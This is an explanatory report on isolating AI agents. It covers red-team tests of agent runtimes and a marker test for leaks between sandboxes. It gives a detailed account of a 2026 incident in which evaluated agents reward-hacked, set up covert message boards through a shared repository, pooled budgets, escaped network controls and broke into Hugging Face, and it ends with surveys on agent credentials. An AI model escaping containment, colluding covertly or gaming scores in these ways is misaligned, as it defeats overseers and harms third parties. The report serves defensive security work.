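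The researchers tested the effects by attacking each agent from a chat account or through a malicious skill. They restored the whole machine to the same saved state before each test. In one test, a user told the agent a secret and another user then asked for it. The next table shows which of five selected attacks succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
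|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another user's data | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Change another user's data | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Have one skill read another skill's private file | yes | not applicable | yes | yes |
| Change the agent's own program | yes | no | no | no |
| Take a secret from the user's home folder | yes | no | no | no |

NemoClaw runs all of OpenClaw inside a container. The container stopped the last two attacks, which target the host or the program itself, but did not separate the users inside it. Nanobot, with its optional sandbox on, blocked all five of the study's attacks on the host and the agent's settings but still revealed one user's secret to another.

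These tests used an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the secret test on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, the agent fetched the secret but returned only a redacted version. The runtime had still given the model access to the secret, so the protection depended on how the model behaved. On OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 revealed the secret.

Three attempts per attack can show that a weakness exists but are too few to estimate how often the attack succeeds. The researchers tested versions from spring 2026, mostly with the recommended settings. They informed the developers, so later versions may behave differently.

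The study proposes giving each tool call its own context, containing only the data it needs, with defined inputs and outputs. An agent that serves several people would also keep a separate session store and working folder for each person. None of the four agents works this way, so the study could not measure how much the change would help or how many tasks it would disrupt.

### A marker test for an operator's own agents

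Wu and colleagues recommend that operators test their own systems with fresh markers. A marker is a random string with no meaning, such as `k7-kettle-93fq`, and no secret is at risk if it travels further than expected. The owner of the shop could test each route like this:

1. Generate a new marker for one sender, one receiver and one route.
2. Have the receiver look for it before the sender has written it. If the receiver finds it, the test is faulty.
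3. Write the marker from the sender's side and read it back there, to confirm that the write worked.
4. Look for it from the receiver's side, using only the receiver's own tools and credentials.
5. Stop the sender, and look again after the receiver's next start.
6. Delete the marker and record the result.

An ordinary script should run these steps inside each agent's sandbox, without calling the language model. A model may refuse an odd request or withhold part of the answer, as GPT-5.5 did, and the owner would then wrongly conclude that the sandbox had blocked access.

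The next table applies the test to the mailbox agent as sender and the purchasing agent as receiver, under the owner's original plan.

| Route | Where the script puts the marker | Result if the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| Network | a small service at the mailbox sandbox's own address | purchasing agent cannot read it |
| Files | working folder, temporary folder and stock list | purchasing agent can read only the copy in the stock list |
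| Caches | any store of downloads or earlier replies that the mailbox agent can write to | purchasing agent cannot find it |
| Accounts | a draft or note in each online service the mailbox agent uses | purchasing agent cannot open it |
| Logs | a harmless tool call | purchasing agent cannot read it; the owner finds it under the mailbox agent's name |

The marker in the stock list should get through, because the owner created that channel on purpose. If it doesn't, the script is probably faulty, and the failed attempts on other routes are weak evidence that those routes are blocked. The network test is worth running even though each sandbox has a list of permitted websites, because a filter on internet traffic may not block traffic to a neighbouring container on the same host.

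The owner should also check whether an agent can change the logs and whether each entry names the right agent. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, and an attacker could get three of them to delete log entries. In an experiment described in *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), the test software kept the session files of all trials in one folder. Some agents used a neighbouring trial's session file, and the log recorded their calls under that trial. The log identified callers by their session files, as many logs identify them by a credential.

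Three agents form six pairs of sender and receiver. Testing five routes for each pair, and repeating each test after a restart, takes 60 checks. Twenty agents would need 3,800, so an operator with many agents has to automate the test or begin with the pairs in which one agent reads text from strangers and the other can spend money.

Reading a marker once proves that a route exists, but it does not show how often agents use the route or whether they would find it without help. To learn that, the owner would have to record traffic on the route during normal work. Even then, an agent that has never used the route may do so when a task or an attacker gives it a reason.

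A failed attempt is harder to interpret because the script may have tried the wrong address or given up too early, or another route may be open that nobody thought to include. Harbor's timeout rules out one direct connection under one set of conditions, but two of its containers might still exchange text in other ways. The test would also miss covert channels, including the timing differences that, according to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), can arise when sandboxes start from the same image. Andronchik and Lokhmakov never count an inconclusive result as a pass, and the owner could do the same by recording "not read" only when the sender's own check succeeded.

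When the marker fails to get through, she can learn more by finding the setting that blocked it. If it gets through with the network on but not with the network off, as in the test of mini-SWE-agent, she knows that turning off the network closes that route and that she should check this setting after an update. If it never gets through and she can't find out why, a software change could open the route without her noticing.

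## Incidents in which shared services and credentials defeated isolation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in separate containers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had found one another through a server they all installed software from. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

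There are two detailed accounts. OpenAI's technical report covers the computer systems and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents wrote to one another and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public details from their text. Because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied on AI agents to read most of them. They warn that these agents often made mistakes, so many of their counts are estimates.

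### One repository for every container

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in test programs. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the network separately. The containers had no direct internet connection, so OpenAI let agents fetch the software packages they often needed from Artifactory, a repository on its internal network. It gave many of them the same credential for the repository, which training runs also used.

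As Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory is not designed to hide one user's activity from another. The shop's owner could create the same weakness by giving her three sandboxes a common download server. The weakness would not appear in her table of permissions, because people rarely think of installing software as a way for agents to communicate.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
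|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | exchanged notes in the repository | no response reported |
| 26 May | reached the internet through a flaw in the repository | a team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | gained administrator rights over the repository | staff investigated an alert but let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | overloaded the repository until it stopped working | rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
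| 8 July | reached the internet again and started new message boards | no alert until 19 July |
| 10–13 July | found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | linked its agents to the attack on 20 July |

During a training run, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It saved the first note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, agents in other containers found notes like this and began adding their own. The credential they used to fetch packages also let them write files, so they did not have to exploit any flaw.

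The shared repository also meant that one failure could affect several agents at once. On 4 July, heavy use by some agents made it unavailable, even though each agent had its own container. While repairing it, OpenAI's staff found that intruders had gained administrator rights. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the unauthorised access but did not separate the agents that used the service.

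### Why removing the credential was not enough

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt repository. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again, this time by writing them in folder names. Creating a folder required only the minimal access needed to install packages.

Removing the shared credential did not give each agent its own storage. Parts of the repository were also readable without a login, which has the same drawback as a shared credential. Isolating the agents would have required both separate credentials and a repository that stopped each agent from seeing what the others stored or requested.

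The marker test described in the previous section could have revealed the channel in May, since one container could save a file and another could read it. A test limited to files might have missed the July channel, because the agents were by then using folder names. An operator would need to test every kind of record that a shared service keeps, including lists of recent requests, and repeat the tests after each repair.

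### A message board with 1,200 agents

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of the agents used the board.

Within three hours of the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. This rate does not apply to all of OpenAI's agents, because the 533 had already chosen to cooperate with others.

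One post can reach every agent that checks the board. In Wu and colleagues' epidemic model, reach this wide lets bad behaviour spread even if each reader is fairly unlikely to adopt it.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, so any agent there could use them. The earlier formula for effective authority covers cases where one agent persuades another to use its permissions, but here the agents reading the board received the permissions themselves.

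Nothing on the board proved who had written a message. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues counted 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### How the agents pooled their budgets

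OpenAI had given the agents different budgets, and some could run for several days. On 9 July, a new agent on the board introduced itself to the agent that had started it. They had the same task, but the newcomer had much more budget left, so the first agent shared its notes and handed over the research. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

Many agents believed their tasks were impossible and worked together on a general way to get a passing score. Some experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent hesitated because it still had some budget. Another told it that its score was already lost, that the result could help hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The hesitant agent's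 last recorded reasoning favoured going ahead, but it is unclear from the account whether it did.

The recruits were in effect pooling their budgets. Suppose an operator caps each of 100 agents at one million tokens so that no task uses more than that. If all 100 agents work on the same task, they can spend 100 million tokens on it without any agent exceeding its cap. The operator's total bill is still limited, but the limit on each task no longer works. The operator can't see this in a ledger that records which agent spent the tokens but not whose task they served.

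The agent that started the board had shared findings that remained after its run ended, and other agents could continue from them with fresh budgets. An operator who relies on short runs to limit what agents can achieve therefore also has to clear any storage that persists between runs.

### One credential for several clusters

The Hugging Face credentials let agents upload data, and flaws in how the company processed uploads let them run commands on its production machines. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from controlling one worker program to having administrator access in several clusters, which are groups of machines that one system manages together. Agents ran code in 41 worker programs and downloaded four private code repositories.

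Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters. The company later published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, one stolen credential gave administrator access to several internal clusters. It belonged to a connector that the clusters shared, and a set-up mistake had given the connector's account far too much authority.

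OpenAI's account of this step is more limited. In it, an agent used the connector's credential to list about 54 destinations and obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster. Other agents then created programs with extensive rights in two more clusters. In both accounts, a credential taken from one part of the system gave access to other parts.

A narrower credential in the same systems limited the damage. One agent obtained a temporary credential for a worker machine that was already compromised, and could read information about that machine and the program running on it. Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to list other resources in the cluster or read stored secrets.

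An agent also used a long-lived password to open an internal database, according to *Every credential was a read*, a blog post from Delinea, which sells access-management software. The agent read the password in a worker program's settings and used it six minutes after taking control of the underlying machine. Hugging Face checked its logs and found no sign that the agent had changed any data in the database. A password that expired quickly or worked only for one approved program might have reduced this risk, though not if the agent already controlled that program.

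### A customer's container at Modal

Agents also took over a container at Modal, a cloud provider, where a customer was running an online application that didn't require a login. The container had freer internet access than OpenAI's own, so the agents used it to contact other services. They also used stolen credentials to connect it to Hugging Face's private network.

Modal stated that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". Wijk and colleagues, who did not study this part of the attack in detail, also report that the agents gained access without compromising Modal's infrastructure. Modal has an interest in defending its product, but the two accounts are consistent.

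Modal's isolation apparently protected its other customers, but it could not protect Hugging Face, because the agents controlled the customer's application, which was allowed to make outgoing connections. If the shop's mailbox agent ran in a well-isolated sandbox with open internet access, an attacker who took it over could likewise use it to attack outside systems.

### A key left in the repository

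A further intrusion into OpenAI's internal systems occurred on 19 July, which the company says did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. In one evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the repository's storage, including what they needed to make a new administrator credential. Because the material remained in shared storage, later agents could use it even if the agents that first obtained the key were no longer running.

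Agents also obtained cloud credentials that let them read 956 secrets in OpenAI's central secret store. Separate passwords do not isolate services if one credential can read the store that holds all the passwords.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI began blocking ExploitGym runs. It required every workload in the affected research environment to use a microVM and initially blocked all outgoing connections. It later removed Artifactory from the environment. By 25 July, it had also stopped all training and use of the research model responsible for most of the attack.

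OpenAI's longer-term changes replace the arrangement in which many containers depended on one shared service.

| Layer | Before the attack | After OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | a container for each run | a virtual machine for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network | centrally set rules that allowed access to package or web services | separate controls on the sandbox and on the cluster |
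| Software packages | a repository shared by many agents | Artifactory removed |
| Other supporting services | possible routes around the network rules | isolated, restricted or replaced |

Removing or dividing the shared service would have prevented the notes in May, but virtual machines would not have, because the agents wrote the notes without leaving their containers. Stronger sandboxes became more important on 9 July, when two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. A second network layer gives the operator another chance to stop such an agent after the first sandbox fails.

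This protection works only if the two network layers are independent. If both trust the same supporting service, an agent that takes over that service may get past both. OpenAI says high-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies stored internet content when they need it. In May, agents used an earlier web cache to create repositories on Hugging Face, so OpenAI also has to test whether the remaining service can carry messages or requests it should block. Wijk and colleagues did not assess whether the new design would prevent another incident.

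### Alignment and production instructions

OpenAI regards the incident as a failure of alignment as well as security. The agents were supposed to solve each test by exploiting a specified flaw, but many looked for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program it could not see. It found a way to copy the program instead and received a reward for the correct answer.

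Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main research model. Agents also learned to communicate through improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant in that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply. Deleting the old messages in July did not remove what the model had learned. The agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed.

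After the attack, OpenAI tested how often agents running with its production instructions and software tried to compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate under the simpler research set-up. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software around the model together, so the experiments do not show how much the instructions alone contributed.

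Even a hundredfold reduction could leave some risk when many agents share a channel. If it applied equally to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would remain, and one of them could post a working password for others to use. This figure is illustrative, because OpenAI did not report how agents with production instructions behave after finding a board full of other agents' work. Operators should test this case, because models readily continued unfinished forbidden work in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

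### The conditions behind the attack

For the evaluation, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but ran here without its usual safeguards.

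Many tasks may also have had no valid solution. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks were ones no model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An agent with a large budget and no valid solution had a reason to keep looking for another route.

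The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's view that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scoring, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had not switched on.

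These conditions make a similar attack much less likely from the shop's agents, but they do not explain the first notes. In May, an agent working on a task unrelated to hacking asked for help because it could not reach a file it needed. A business's agent could be blocked in a similar way if a supplier's website is down or a document is missing. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

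### Boundaries that held

Investigators usually start with the damage and trace the steps that caused it, so incident reports rarely describe boundaries that held. A blocked request may leave only a line in a log, and an attack that fails completely may never be reported publicly. Readers therefore learn about many controls only when an attacker gets past them.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. Security controls may not have caused most of these failures, since an action can also fail because an agent uses the wrong address or writes a faulty command. To judge a control, an operator needs to know how many attempts reached it and how many got through, and the published total does not give these counts for each control.

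OpenAI's report includes several attempts that failed or had little effect.

| What the agents attempted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reach outside websites through the newly rebuilt repository on 6 July | three early attempts failed, but agents found another way on 8 July |
| Connect directly to the internet from a compromised sandbox host | OpenAI's network controls refused, but the agent got out through the repository |
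| Change one of Hugging Face's private code repositories | the change never reached a released product |
| Replace trusted test software in OpenAI's shared storage | the replacement worked, but OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran it |

The network controls worked as intended on the direct route but did not contain the agent, because it could get out through the repository. In the last case, the control failed, and harm was apparently avoided only because no workload ran the replacement. Investigators who recorded only the final damage would miss both facts.

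The agents' own behavior also prevented some damage. Fortune quotes a remark that every destructive cloud command the agents issued used a setting that only simulates the action. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. An operator cannot rely on such restraint as a boundary, because another agent with the same access might act differently.

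The attack also slowed when many agents stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 on 12 July, for a reason nobody has explained. They included all 11 agents that the investigators' AI analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, but we cannot tell from the reports whether its response would have been as effective against all 700.

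An operator can collect better evidence by logging refusals as well as successful actions. If the shop goes a year without a bad order, the €1,000 limit may have blocked fifty, or no agent may have tried to place one. The owner can tell the difference only if the supplier or the credential broker records each refused order, along with the agent that sent it and the limit that stopped it.

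## Surveys and field measurements of agents' access

Staff surveys, and some security companies' counts of agents and keys in their customers' live systems, give evidence of how many operators share credentials between agents or leave old access in place. Incident reports don't show how common these practices are. The main figures come from 1Password, Semperis, Delinea, Arrakis Security and Token Security. All five sell security products, so they benefit if readers conclude that agents have too much access. 1Password, for example, is building a credential broker, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*.

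### Three surveys of staff

In *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, Atwell (2026) describes a survey of employees in technical jobs. Semperis' *The State of Identity Security in the AI Era* is about how organisations register agents. Delinea (2026) asked IT and security leaders how they enforce their rules on AI.

| | Atwell, for 1Password | Semperis | Delinea |
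|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 employees of US firms with at least 250 staff | 1,100 organisations in eight countries | 2,254 leaders at organisations with at least 500 staff that use AI, in eight countries |
| Date | May and June 2026 | early 2026 | published in September 2026 |
| Subject | whether agents keep access after a task | whether the organisation registers, authenticates and authorises AI identities | whether AI access ends automatically with the session |
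| Base of the figure | developers, half of the sample | all organisations | all the IT and security leaders |
| Result | 40% grant persistent access | 65% yes, 27% partially, 6% do not track them | 42% have no automatic removal |

The 40% is a share of developers, about 200 of them, and not of agents or companies. One developer may run fifty agents, and several respondents may work for the same company. Only 46% of the developers ran agents in production, so some of the persistent access may be to test systems. Some of it may also be necessary, as with the shop's mailbox agent, which answers email all day. In a later post, 1Password describes the 40% as a share of "technical employees", which would also include the IT and security staff.

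A company whose agents share credentials could truthfully answer yes to the question from Semperis. If the shop's three agents all used one registered account, the owner could still say that she registers, authenticates and authorises them. Sarah Cecchetti, head of product management at Semperis, also points out that giving every agent an entry in the staff directory could make the directory grow to hundreds of times its normal size, because some agents exist for only 30 seconds.

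Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports Delinea's 42% figure for AI access in general, not only for agents. Organisations without automatic removal may still revoke access on a schedule or after an audit, or rely on employees to disconnect the tool. Revoking a credential may not stop an agent at once, since some organisations need more time to end an open session.

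An earlier survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers by Delinea (2026), which sells an alternative to permanent privileged access, found that 59% lacked a workable one for agents and other software. Some companies may therefore leave permanent access in place because their systems can't grant access temporarily.

Few companies can cut off an agent quickly. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK for *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026). In the survey, 58% said they had revoked an agent's access during a live incident, but only 6% said they could do so within an hour.

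Staff can also be wrong about their own systems. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, another vendor. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had enforced this. In 1Password's survey, half of the respondents who called their company's approach to agents "highly secure" also reported that they could not fully see which agents were using credentials.

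### Counts in customers' systems

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. The study also found that 19% of agents used non-expiring keys or tokens stored in their settings.

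An agent that has not run for a long time may still be in use. If the bookkeeping agent ran only once a quarter, to prepare the shop's tax return, it would often count as idle at 60 days but never at 180, so quarterly schedules cannot explain the 44%. Idle agents can still do harm, because outsiders could start about a quarter of them through a web address that accepts unsigned requests, and those agents would run with whatever access they still had.

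Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* covers chatbots that employees have connected to company systems, such as a custom version of ChatGPT that can query a sales database. Among Token Security's customers, 51% of these chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials, which are fixed keys written into the settings, instead of OAuth. The company found that 65.4% of the chatbots had never run but still had active access. The company does not state how many customers or chatbots it counted, or when.

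The 51% is a share of actions, so a chatbot with ten actions counts ten times. It also doesn't measure how often chatbots share keys, because a fixed key may belong to one chatbot or several. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, attributes the fixed keys mainly to convenience. He says a fixed key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and most business users who build chatbots don't understand OAuth.

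These counts do not depend on what staff remember or admit, but they cover only the two companies' customers. These customers may have more agents than other companies, or may have started to clean up their access, so the figures could be too high or too low for companies in general. Large customers can also skew percentages calculated across all agents. If one customer has 3,000 idle agents and 50 others have 20 busy agents each, 75% of the agents are idle, even though 50 of the 51 customers have no idle agents.

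Unused access is also common outside AI. Semperis, citing a 2023 Microsoft report, says that 80% of workload identities, the accounts that programs use, are effectively abandoned but keep their access. In The Hacker News' *Agent AI is Coming. Are You Ready?* (2026), the vendor Orchid Security reports that 40% of all company accounts no longer had an authorised user. The definitions differ too much for a close comparison, but the 76% does not show that companies neglect agents more than other software.

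### Shared credentials and spending caps

The most direct figure on shared credentials comes from the news outlet VentureBeat, whose *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that 69% of companies let at least some of their agents use the same key or service account. AInauten's *The agent security gap* gives the sample as 107 enterprises. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* reports a later round, in which nearly two-thirds of agent fleets had shared credentials. Gravitee asked a stricter question and found that 17% of organisations give each agent its own identity.

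Figures on agents' access can change meaning when people repeat them. The original figure was that 45.6% of technical teams rely on shared keys when one agent calls another, but The Nexus Guard's *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials* reports it as a share of agents.

None of these figures comes from a university, a government agency or an insurer. Insurers' figures would be especially useful because insurers also know how many customers made no claim. None of the sources shows how many operators set a hard cap on their agents' spending. The closest is Delinea's (2026) survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders about AI in critical business applications. Of the 879 who used it, 84% reported at least one AI-related problem in the past year, such as an incorrect transaction. Delinea's announcement gives no figure for spending limits.

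The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed more than 500 security professionals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that 92% of organisations do not replace machine credentials every 90 days, for fear of breaking service accounts. That figure covers all kinds of software, not just agents. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* adds that no more than 40% of organisations used any given safeguard for agents, such as approvals, sandboxing or audit trails.

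The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, but the vendor Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, only 21% of respondents' organisations had a formal process for retiring agents.

### Excess access and reported incidents

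Several of these publishers connect excess access with harm. In 1Password's survey, 27% of respondents said their company had suffered a security incident or breach from overprivileged non-human identities. Among developers who use agents, the figure was 33%. The question covered all accounts that software uses, not only those of agents. It counted only incidents that respondents attributed to excess access, so it doesn't show how often companies with narrower access had incidents.

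VentureBeat reports an incident or near miss at 47 of the 74 companies that allowed sharing (63.5%) and at 9 of the 22 where every agent had its own identity (40.9%). The difference is 22.6 percentage points, but the second group is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +46 points. VentureBeat also reports that about a third of the companies give every agent its own identity. That would be about 35 companies, so it is unclear why the comparison includes only 22.

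A larger survey could narrow the interval, but the groups might still differ in other ways. A company with 200 agents probably has more trouble keeping their accounts separate than a company with three, and it has more agents that can fail. Some companies may separate accounts because of an incident. In Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026), a vendor's survey of 400 leaders, 61% had revoked or replaced agents' credentials after a suspected exposure. A company that separated its agents' accounts at that point would appear in a later survey as having both separate accounts and an incident.

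Companies that log more also notice more incidents. Suppose that 40 of every 100 companies have an incident, whether or not their agents share credentials. Companies with shared credentials notice half of these incidents, so 20 of every 100 report one. Companies with separate credentials have better logs and notice 90%, so 36 of every 100 report one. Separate credentials would then appear to increase incidents by 80%, although they had no effect on the actual rate.

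Published surveys have linked stronger security controls to both more and fewer incidents. Gravitee reports that financial companies have the strongest controls but also the most incidents, at 66% compared with 52% for all respondents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers* describes a survey of 750 security staff by SpyCloud, a security vendor. In that survey, organisations that could detect stolen session cookies, which let a thief take over a login, reported fewer identity-related incidents than those that could not (37% against 50%). Neither result shows whether the controls caused the difference.

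### A trial of separate accounts

Researchers could test giving agents separate accounts by working with operators that already plan to do so. They would randomly choose which operators switch first and compare them with those still waiting. They should assign agents that work together as a group, because one agent's failure can affect the others.

Separate accounts usually come with narrower permissions, so the trial would need three versions to tell the two effects apart.

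| Version | Accounts | Permissions of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | one for the whole group | everything that any agent in the group needs |
| B | one for each agent | everything that any agent in the group needs |
| C | one for each agent | only what that agent needs |

Comparing A with B would show the benefit of being able to identify and shut off a single agent, and comparing B with C would show the benefit of narrower permissions. All three versions should use the same models, memory, tasks and budgets. The researchers should record every agent's actions with the same separate logging system, so that B and C don't look worse just because their own logs are better.

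The main outcome should be how far a failure spreads. Separate accounts don't stop a hostile email from deceiving the first agent, so the number of incidents might stay the same even if losses fell sharply. The researchers could count the records and money a failed agent reached beyond its own job, and measure how long the operator took to stop it. They should also count the legitimate tasks each version completed, in case the restrictions block useful work.

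Such a trial would have to be large, because serious failures are probably rare. If failures spread in 10% of groups per year under one version and 5% under another, the researchers would need about 430 groups per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer groups if they planted harmless failures, such as an email that tells the mailbox agent to have a dummy product ordered. If these spread in 60% of groups under one version and 40% under the other, they would need only about 95 groups per version. Planted failures would show how well each version contains a known problem, but the researchers would still need to observe normal operation to learn how often such problems occur.
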